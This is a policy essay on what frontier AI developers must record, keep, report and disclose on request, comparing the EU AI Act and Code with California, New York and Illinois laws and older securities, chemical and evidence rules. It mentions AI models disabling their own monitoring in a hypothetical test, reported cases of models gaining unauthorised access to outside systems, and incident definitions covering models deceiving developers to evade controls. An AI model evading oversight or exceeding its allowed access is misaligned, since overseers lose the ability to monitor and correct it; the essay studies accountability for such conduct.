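# Contemporaneous recording and on-request disclosure duties for frontier AI developers

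## Recording, keeping, reporting and answering requests

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold to decide which companies count, and they often use computing power. A US executive order, since rescinded, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe such thresholds as often imperfect but necessary.

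Frontier AI developers hold most of the evidence about how safe their models are. Anyone can question a released model, but only its developer can see which data went into it, which tests it failed during development, and what the engineers argued about in the week before launch. Kolt and colleagues described an information deficit between industry and government, and proposed that developers close it by reporting. Yet a developer can report, or hand over to a court, only what a person or software has recorded. The most useful record is usually a contemporaneous one, which the people or systems involved make when the event happens or very soon after. How much of this recording should the law require, and who should be allowed to read the records?

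### One model's life, and the records it leaves

To build a model, staff first gather text, code and images, and filter out material they do not want the model to learn from. This work produces provenance records, which trace each source through the pipeline, and filtering logs, which list the filter rules and how much material staff removed. Training follows, often for weeks or months. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and periodically saves a copy of them all, called a checkpoint. A change log records changes to the training code and its settings.

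Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Some are automatic benchmarks, and in others a "red team" plays the attacker and tries to make the model misbehave. Each run can leave a transcript, which is the full log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and any written reasoning. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list evidence of this kind for every stage, from the company's safety framework and board minutes to its incident reports, and pair each item with a check that an auditor could make. One check compares the version of the model that was safety-tested with the version that customers received, which is possible only if the company has kept both.

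Developers often use their models internally before release to write code, generate training data and evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes facts to disclose about this stage, such as how long the models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. After release, customers' use produces access logs, security alerts, incident reports and near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not.

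Software creates many records automatically. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish passive record-keeping, in which a system logs events automatically, from active record-keeping, in which a person has to enter information, such as the reason for an action. They surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems across many industries, not specifically at frontier developers. 87% said their organisation recorded information automatically, and 47% said people kept some records by hand.

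The records that people have to write themselves matter more for AI safety than their volume suggests, because automatic logs don't capture why someone made a decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier ones include which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

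### Four duties

The law can require a company to record such information, keep it, report it, and provide it on request. These duties are easy to confuse because one statute often contains several of them. A US workplace-safety rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, contains all four, with separate timing rules for each.

| Duty | What a company must do | Version in the workplace-injury rule |
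|---|---|---|
| Recording duty | Create a record that might otherwise never exist | Enter each qualifying injury in a log within 7 calendar days |
| Retention duty | Keep an existing record, unaltered, for a set time | Save the log for 5 years after the year it covers |
| Reporting duty | Tell an authority or the public unasked, usually by a deadline | Report a death within 8 hours |
| On-request duty | Hand over information only when someone entitled to it asks | Give an authorised official copies within 4 business hours |

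An employer can have a duty to report without a duty to keep records. One with ten or fewer staff normally keeps no injury log but must still report a death. The rule also opens with a note that recording an injury does not mean anyone was at fault, which makes it less risky for employers to record injuries honestly. The retention clause allows original entries to be lost. Employers must update the log during the five years they keep it, and when a case changes they may remove the original entry instead of striking it through. A better rule for AI evidence would require developers to keep the original.

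An invented case shows what each duty does. Nine days before a planned release, a developer tests its new model on a simulated company network. In 4 of 200 runs, the model switches off the software that monitors it. An engineer rewords the instructions and repeats the test, and the model leaves the software on in all 200 runs. In a short meeting, a manager decides that the original wording caused the behavior, and the developer releases the model on schedule. Seven months later, a customer complains that the model has disabled monitoring on a live system.

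If the developer has only a recording duty, it must write down both results, the change of wording and the manager's reason that day. The manager may think harder before signing, but nobody outside the company learns anything, and the company may lawfully delete the file a month later. If the developer has only a retention duty, it must keep whatever records exist but need not create any. When the customer complains, the original 200 transcripts are still on a server, but the manager's reason is lost because nobody wrote it down.

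Under a reporting duty, an authority could learn of the result early enough to object before release. That depends on the threshold for reporting and on who applies it, because a manager who thinks the test was at fault will probably see nothing to report. Under an on-request duty alone, the authority learns nothing until the complaint gives it a reason to ask, and then it receives only the records that still exist. If there are none, the developer may be able to answer truthfully and completely by saying so.

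### Requests without records, records without readers

Freedom-of-information law has long imposed a duty to disclose on request, and *Data Deserts and the Duty to Document* (LoMonte, 2026) reviews how that duty has worked. American agencies have to produce only records that exist. When the *Chicago Tribune* asked an Illinois regulator how many complaints it had received about particular doctors, the agency replied that it would have to count them by hand from paper files, and an appeals court agreed that it didn't have to. An Arizona court reached a similar result over figures on children who were abused or neglected in state foster placements. The Information and Privacy Commissioners of Canada concluded that public bodies that create no records can effectively avoid scrutiny.

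Frontier developers face stronger demands for information than a journalist's letter. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2 October 2026) reported that California's attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, in an inquiry that began after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators can often question witnesses as well as demand documents, but a witness questioned in the seventh month after an incident is relying on memory, which later events will have influenced.

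AI law already has gaps between what must be disclosed and what must be recorded. In the European Union, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), there is a period of roughly sixteen months when people have a right to an explanation of an AI agent's credit decision but nobody is legally required to have kept the record behind it. US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't settle what evidence they must keep, as LaRoche observed in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026). A Justice Department memorandum of 3 December 2026 directs prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records are enough to reliably establish what its AI did. The memorandum creates no new legal obligation, Robinson notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026).

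A developer can keep a record of an incident and still not know about it because nobody has read the record. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a cybersecurity test in January. The transcript had existed all along, but an earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which found three similar incidents, had missed the set that contained it. Staff came across that set only because they were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

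Having someone read a developer's records may not be enough to reduce risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), documentation does not reduce risk directly, and only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, which means having to explain a decision, from accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to correction or a penalty.

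LoMonte describes the US Federal Records Act as a recording duty that almost nobody can enforce. The Act requires federal agencies to document their decisions, but judges dismissed one lawsuit because it challenged an agency's record-keeping too broadly and another because it complained of isolated violations. Private firms that break the record-keeping rules that apply to them can face substantial civil and criminal penalties. Such penalties are some reason to expect a recording duty on AI developers to work better than the Act, provided somebody inspects the records.

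### Six questions for sorting information

Applying every duty to everything would bury developer and regulator alike. Six questions help to decide which duty suits a given piece of information.

Spoken reasons are lost immediately unless someone records them, so only a recording duty can preserve them. Automatic logs are deleted on a schedule. Gomez and colleagues illustrate this retention failure with a sample audit finding in which routine deletion had purged key incident data before the investigation.

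What a developer needs to record at the time depends partly on what can be reconstructed later. A developer that keeps the checkpoint, test code and settings can rerun an evaluation a year later and should get a similar score, so it may not need to store every intermediate result. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), investigators of a serious incident have to identify the state of the system as well as what happened. For similar reasons, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for the exact model and system version in each incident report, and for a change log with every new model version. A rerun cannot show which results a manager had seen on the day of a decision, so the developer has to record that at the time.

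A company should write down its judgements before acting on them, because hindsight or self-interest can change records of judgements more easily than records of measurements. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of the 100 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who made mass changes to data to fit their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a subtler problem, in which a company logs an objection after making the decision. The record then shows that someone heard the critic, but not whether the critic could have changed anything.

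A short reporting deadline makes sense only where the recipient could do something useful by acting quickly. The workplace rule gives employers 8 hours to report a death and 24 hours to report a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Employers record lesser injuries in the log and an annual summary. An AI agent running uncontrolled on someone else's network should have a deadline close to 8 hours, but a small drop in a benchmark score doesn't need one that short.

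If a record leaks, details of internal safeguards could help attackers, or help a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, to evade those safeguards. Charnock and colleagues, who raise both dangers, suggest publishing summaries and giving the detail to regulators and trusted third parties. Kolt and colleagues would send information about training runs only to governments, but would also share findings on risks and incidents with independent experts and with developers that contribute their own reports. Sensitivity is mostly a reason to limit who sees a record and a weaker reason not to make one, though a company that fears theft or a lawsuit may disagree.

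Keeping records raises problems of volume and privacy. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts in all to find its four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Some customers use AI under "zero data retention", which Robinson describes as an arrangement in which the provider, with some exceptions, does not store prompts and outputs. A broad retention duty would conflict with that promise. The manager's reason in the invented case, by contrast, fits in two sentences. It is a strong candidate for a recording duty because it is lost at once unless someone writes it down, nobody can reconstruct it later, and hindsight would make it look better. It is harder to decide whether developers should have to keep the 400 transcripts from the two rounds of testing.

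### Where older rules come in

Other industries have had some of these duties for decades. Records-retention law is a useful precedent because it has required firms to keep messages they would sometimes have preferred not to keep. Clinical trial registration requires researchers to state what they will measure before they know the results, and a recording duty for AI evaluations would require something close to this. Flight recorders capture events when nobody has time to take notes, and rules limit who may hear the audio. In securities disclosure, people have long argued over which news is important enough to tell the public promptly and what should happen to a company that withholds it.

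## What laws on frontier AI require today

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each adopted rules for frontier developers. The EU's and California's rules are in force, while New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All four require developers to report a lot without being asked, but are much less demanding about what developers must record while training and testing a model. Only the EU comes close to requiring a full record.

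### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers of these models to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date, so that they can give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the training process, the key design choices and the reasons for them. This is a recording duty because a provider that has not drawn up the documentation has broken the law even if nobody asks to see it.

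The European Commission's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains how to comply. Companies that sign it keep this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields. But the Act doesn't require providers to record a decision on the day they make it, so a provider could reconstruct its rationale months later and still have a complete file.

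Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that these apply to any company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model it offers in the EU, a tenth of the American threshold. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can grant a waiver. The details are in another chapter of the code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed this chapter, and Meta has declined. A company that hasn't signed must show compliance another way, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that it may receive more requests for information.

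Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. They can take up to 15 more business days if they send an interim version and the Office believes they are acting in good faith. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, an account of how staff ran and scored the evaluations, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

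Five samples can easily miss a rare failure. In the invented case described earlier, a model switched off its monitoring software in 4 of 200 test runs. If the developer draws five of those 200 transcripts at random, the chance that at least one shows the behaviour is

1 − (196 × 195 × 194 × 193 × 192) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.097,

or about 10%. Signatories must also provide any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a systemic risk, which ought to catch the four failures. The developer decides which transcripts those are, though, and a manager who blames the test instructions may leave them out. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample later, but that helps only if the developer still has the transcripts.

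Signatories must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It is less clear whether they must keep all 200 transcripts or only a thorough write-up of the evaluation. Measure 10.1 of the Code also requires signatories to track the key decisions in their risk assessment, which would probably include the manager's decision to disregard the first round of tests. As with the technical documentation, the Code sets no deadline for recording that decision.

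Signatories update a Model Report when its safety justification no longer holds, for example because further training has changed what the model can do or a serious incident or near miss has occurred. They normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. Each update includes a changelog, with a date and version number, that explains what changed and why.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents start when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own parameters out of the company. It has 10 days to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights law. It must report even if it only has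 a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. If it doesn't yet have a required fact, it must say so in the report. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It must keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

The final report includes a root-cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, so providers need logs from before it happened. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants providers to document relevant information continuously, because the early signs of an incident may have disappeared by the time a provider learns of it. The Commission also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, much like the note that opens the US workplace-injury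 rule.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the three American laws have in common

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) served as a model for New York and Illinois. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly identical definitions.

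Each law requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

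Developers write all of these documents for outsiders. None of the three laws requires a developer to record a test when staff run it, a change to a training run, or who approved a release and why. The legislators seem to have assumed that such records would exist. An official could check a published summary only against the original results, which the developer may already have lawfully deleted. The closest the laws come to requiring a developer to record its reasons is that it must publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its framework.

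The three laws share one retention clause, which requires a developer that redacts a document before publishing it, for example to protect trade secrets or security, to keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause doesn't cover test results that were never in the document. SB 53 also gives officials no specific right to see what the developer has kept, so California's attorney general would have to use general powers, such as issuing a subpoena like the one OpenAI received.

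A developer may face no fine under these laws for breaking the retention clause. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. The lists of finable violations in New York and Illinois also omit failure to retain. A developer could close this gap by committing to retention in its framework. If it promises there to keep evaluation records for ten years and deletes them after two, the state can fine it for breaking the promise.

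### Incidents that developers must report to the states

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define it in the same way:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
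- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas the EU Code requires updates and a root-cause analysis. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the fines apply only to large ones.

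In the invented case, the developer would probably not have to report anything to any of the three states. The definition excludes the four failures if the developer's staff designed the test to see whether the model would disable monitoring. Otherwise, they count only if the model used deception and the result showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Seven months later, the model disables monitoring on a customer's system, but the definition covers only the developer's own monitoring. The developer has to tell the state about that failure only if it leads to deaths, injuries or enormous damage.

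### Where New York and Illinois go further

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the amended act. Section 1429 allows this office to make rules and to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. New York could therefore close some gaps without a new statute, but the section refers to reporting and publication, so it is uncertain whether the office could require companies to create records.

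Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in New York and renew it at least every two years. The statement names three people to receive government inquiries, but the act doesn't specify what they must produce in reply. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. For more serious violations, the maximum fine is $1 million for the first and $3 million for any later one.

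Illinois has the same maximum fines, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026.

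On request, the developer must give the auditor, a private firm, all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security reasons, the developer may make auditors read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact what it shows them, so they may learn no more than the public does.

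The auditor must check compliance with Section 10 of SB 315, which contains the duties on frameworks and transparency reports. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so the auditor has no express duty to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have, though they would look at the incident procedures in the developer's framework. The audit may still improve record-keeping, because an auditor who finds no evidence that staff followed the framework can report a material deviation. This gives companies a reason to keep records that the act doesn't require.

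### The recording duty that California and New York dropped

Legislators in California and New York once passed a recording duty for safety tests. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. Section 22603(b)(2) would have required them to "record, as and when reasonably possible" the specific tests and results used in that assessment, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep the record for as long as the model was available plus five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

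Section 1421(1)(d) of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, had almost the same wording. The governor signed that version in December 2025, but a March 2026 amendment repealed it and replaced it with a new article that doesn't include the recording duty.

The lost clause's deadline, "as and when reasonably possible", was looser than the seven-day limit for entries in a workplace-injury log. The clause also covered only tests "used in" an assessment, so the manager in the invented case might have argued that the assessment used only the second round of 200 runs. It didn't require developers to record the reason for a release. Even so, it would have made them keep enough detail about the tests behind their safety claims for an outsider to repeat those tests.

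Both bills also required developers to keep the unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, and to show it to the attorney general on request. SB 1047 would have let courts weigh the quality of a developer's records when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Good records would have helped a company defend itself, which seems a better incentive than a fine alone.

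Some of these provisions survived in a weaker form. All three state laws include the five-year period, but they apply it to information that developers redact from published documents. Illinois kept SB 1047's annual audit and its retention period, the time a model is deployed plus five years, which it applies to the audit report. None of the three laws kept the attorney general's right to see unredacted documents on request or the duty to record tests. New York also lowered its maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

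### The laws compared

The EU column combines the AI Act, which applies to all providers, with the Code, which applies only to signatories.

| Duty | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes; enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
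| Recording | Technical documentation, evaluations, key risk decisions, serious incidents | Written framework; no duty to record tests or release decisions | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit report |
| Retention | 10 years for model and safety documentation; 5 years for incidents | 5 years for redacted information | 5 years for redacted information | 5 years for redacted information; deployment plus 5 years for audit reports |
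| Reporting at release | Model Report to the AI Office, almost unredacted | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary in machine-readable form |
| Reporting incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
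| On-request | Technical documentation; further evaluation samples | No specific clause | No specific clause | Necessary materials to the auditor; redacted audit report to officials |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Do these laws demand too little or too much?

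*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes the reasoning behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step, and argues that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In the year after the law passed, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

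The definitions in SB 53 support this criticism. If a model breaks into a company's database, injures nobody and causes $50 million in damage, its developer will usually have no duty to report the incident. Developers also have no duty to report incidents involving models they trained using fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable those models are. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from a state department, which the legislature can ignore.

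The lack of a recording duty is a more basic weakness, and a wider definition of incidents wouldn't cure it.

Companies can reasonably complain about duplicate reporting. Suppose an AI agent carries out an unsupervised cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage across America and Europe. Its developer would have to report to one authority in New York and two in Illinois within 72 hours, to the EU's AI Office within 5 days, and to California within 15 days. Each jurisdiction defines the start of its deadline slightly differently, and the EU asks for much more detail than the states. The people best able to write these reports may also be the ones trying to stop the attack. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* adds that the EU Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes, and that its criteria for reporting serious incidents remain unclear.

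No state law lets a developer meet its reporting duty by reporting to another state. All three laws have a procedure for accepting compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, but Illinois requires the federal rule to include independent audits, and New York would still require copies of incident reports. A federal bill such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) does not affect these duties unless it becomes law.

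Complying with all the state laws is less burdensome than their number suggests, because the states copied so much from one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national compliance standard. A company that meets the shortest deadline and writes the most detailed framework will satisfy most of each state's requirements. The main exception is Illinois's audit requirement, which applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

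Most of the duplication is in reporting. Legislators could reduce the burden without losing any evidence by agreeing on a single incident form that all the authorities accept. A duty to record safety tests would add work, and the amount would depend mainly on whether the duty covered every transcript. But one good internal record could supply the facts for every report.

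## Records-retention law

A developer can draw all its reports from one internal record only if it makes and keeps that record. American law has required stockbrokers to make and keep records since the 1940s, and it requires chemical companies to keep a file of complaints about their products. Most other companies in the United States, including AI developers, may delete most of their files until they can foresee a lawsuit or an investigation.

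### What stockbrokers must keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sets recording and retention duties in two separate rules. Rule 17a-3, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires firms to "make and keep current" books that include an itemised daily record of all purchases and sales. Rule 17a-4, set out in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires brokers to keep their main trading records for at least six years and their business communications for at least three. Both must be easily accessible for the first two years.

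The communications clause covers everything a firm sends or receives about its business, including internal memos. Staff don't decide which messages are important enough to keep, so they can't make that choice in the firm's favour.

Another clause applies when a firm decides whether to notify its customers of a data breach. The firm must keep, for three years, a written record of its investigation, its decision and the basis for that decision. An inspector can therefore review the decision even if the firm notified nobody. The American laws on frontier AI have no equivalent clause.

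The rule is less strict about records that a firm can recreate. Brokers generate reports to review unusual activity in customers' accounts, and they can either keep each report for 18 months or produce it promptly on request. If the firm has changed its software and can no longer recreate the report in its original format, it must also supply a record explaining each change. If it can't recreate the report at all, it must supply the settings used to generate it. A similar clause would suit AI evaluations that a developer can rerun.

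For many years brokers had to store electronic records in a "write once" format, which nobody can overwrite or erase. In 2022 the SEC added the option of a system that allows changes but keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion, identifies who made it, and can recreate the original. Write-once storage would suit finished test transcripts, while the audit trail would suit documents that staff revise often, such as a risk assessment. Either would protect original entries better than the workplace-injury rule does, but someone who controls the storage system could still alter the records, and preventing that requires technical remedies.

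Brokers must give SEC staff copies promptly when asked. A senior executive or an unaffiliated third party must also sign an undertaking to provide the electronic records if the firm fails to. On cost, the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) argues that any prudent broker would keep most of these records anyway. A frontier developer would probably keep its evaluation results anyway too, because it needs them to improve its models, but it is less likely to keep a record of its reasons for a release.

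### Business on private phones

In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because employees had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had kept none of the messages. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined the bank another $75 million. The employees who broke the retention rule included managing directors and supervisors whose job was to enforce it. During the same period, the firm answered SEC subpoenas, often without searching its employees' personal phones.

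In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 other firms a combined $1.1 billion for the same practice, and by late 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties. The rule was enforceable because the SEC did not have to prove that the missing messages concealed fraud, which nobody can do once the messages are lost. In 2024 the SEC charged the investment bank Qatalyst Partners but imposed no penalty, because the bank had reported itself and fixed the problem.

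The fines are mixed evidence for retention duties. Senior staff at major banks ignored a clear rule for years and stopped only when the regulator started looking for gaps in the records. An AI developer's engineers could just as easily move an awkward discussion to a private app, so a retention duty should depend on a message's subject, whatever device or app carried it. Even then, the duty wouldn't cover in-person conversations.

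### How chemical law sorts safety information

Section 8 of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, requires chemical companies to keep some safety information on file and report other information to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under section 8(c), companies must keep records of allegations that a substance has caused a significant adverse reaction in people or the environment. The EPA defines an allegation as a statement made without formal proof or regard for evidence. Companies must keep allegations about their employees' health for 30 years and all others for five. They don't have to send these records to the EPA unless it asks.

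Section 8(e) covers stronger evidence. A company that obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a substance presents a substantial risk must inform the EPA immediately. In its guidance, the EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days in most cases and within 24 hours for emergency contamination.

The file's main strength is its low threshold. A company has to record a complaint even if it thinks the complaint is wrong, so nobody has to establish the cause first. One worker's rash may mean nothing, but ten similar complaints about one solvent are worth investigating, and the EPA requires companies to keep allegations searchable by alleged cause. To limit the volume, the EPA exempts effects on people that are already well known. AI developers could keep a similar file. They would record a customer's complaint that a model had switched off monitoring, even if they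 suspected that the customer had set it up badly, but could leave out routine complaints about factual errors.

The weakness is that the company decides when its evidence is strong enough to report. In 1981 DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers and found that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, had passed from a mother to her unborn child. It didn't tell the EPA, which learned of the result two decades later from a lawyer for people who lived near the plant. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability.

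Other companies besides DuPont had also failed to report information to the EPA. In 1991 the agency offered reduced, fixed penalties to companies that searched their own files for information they should have reported, and the companies handed over more than 10,000 studies. The reporting duty had failed on a large scale, but the EPA could partly repair the damage because the companies had kept the studies. This is a good argument for requiring AI developers to keep records alongside any duty to report serious risks. If a developer misjudges what to report, or pretends to have misjudged it, an inspector can still find the evidence later.

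### Why courts prefer records made at the time

American courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy.

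Courts admit routine business records as evidence because people are more accurate when their memory is fresh and their employer relies on the record for its daily work. They also have less motive to shape a routine entry than a statement about a dispute. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement that its train driver, who had since died, gave two days after a collision at a crossing. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a business record because it was useful mainly for litigation, not for running the railway.

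Courts would probably treat a frontier developer similarly. If its staff routinely log the reason for every release, the developer may be able to use the log to defend itself. An account its lawyers prepare after an accident is much less likely to qualify. The developer's opponents need the exception less, because they can usually use a company's own statements against it. Rule 803(7) also lets a court treat a missing entry as evidence that something didn't happen, if the business regularly recorded events of that kind. A company that consistently logs safety objections could therefore use the log to show that nobody objected to a particular release.

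### Legal holds and lost evidence

Companies without a specific retention duty must still stop deleting relevant material, even routinely, once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Lawyers call this a legal hold. The leading case on this duty is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), in which Laura Zubulake, a saleswoman, sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination. UBS staff had deleted relevant emails, and the judge later told the jury that it could assume those emails would have hurt the bank's case. The jury awarded Zubulake more than $29 million.

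Courts call the loss or destruction of evidence spoliation. Since December 2015, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has governed it for electronic information in federal lawsuits. The rule applies only if a party had a duty to preserve the information but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and if nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting that side tell the jury about the loss. Taft's *The Purpose of Proposed Rule 37(e)* discusses the limit on these measures.

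Courts can impose severe measures, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, only if the party specifically intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence (Allman, 2024). Before 2015, several federal appeals courts had held that negligence could be enough (*Rule 37(e)*, 2015). The drafters tightened the standard because fear of sanctions had led companies to spend too much on saving data, according to their committee note, reproduced by e-Discovery Team.

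The change was reasonable for ordinary lawsuits, but it makes legal holds a weak safeguard for AI safety evidence. If a developer carelessly lets its software delete the transcripts of a dangerous test, a court can do little more than repair the harm to the other side's case. Proving intent would be difficult, especially if the deletion followed a schedule the company had set long before.

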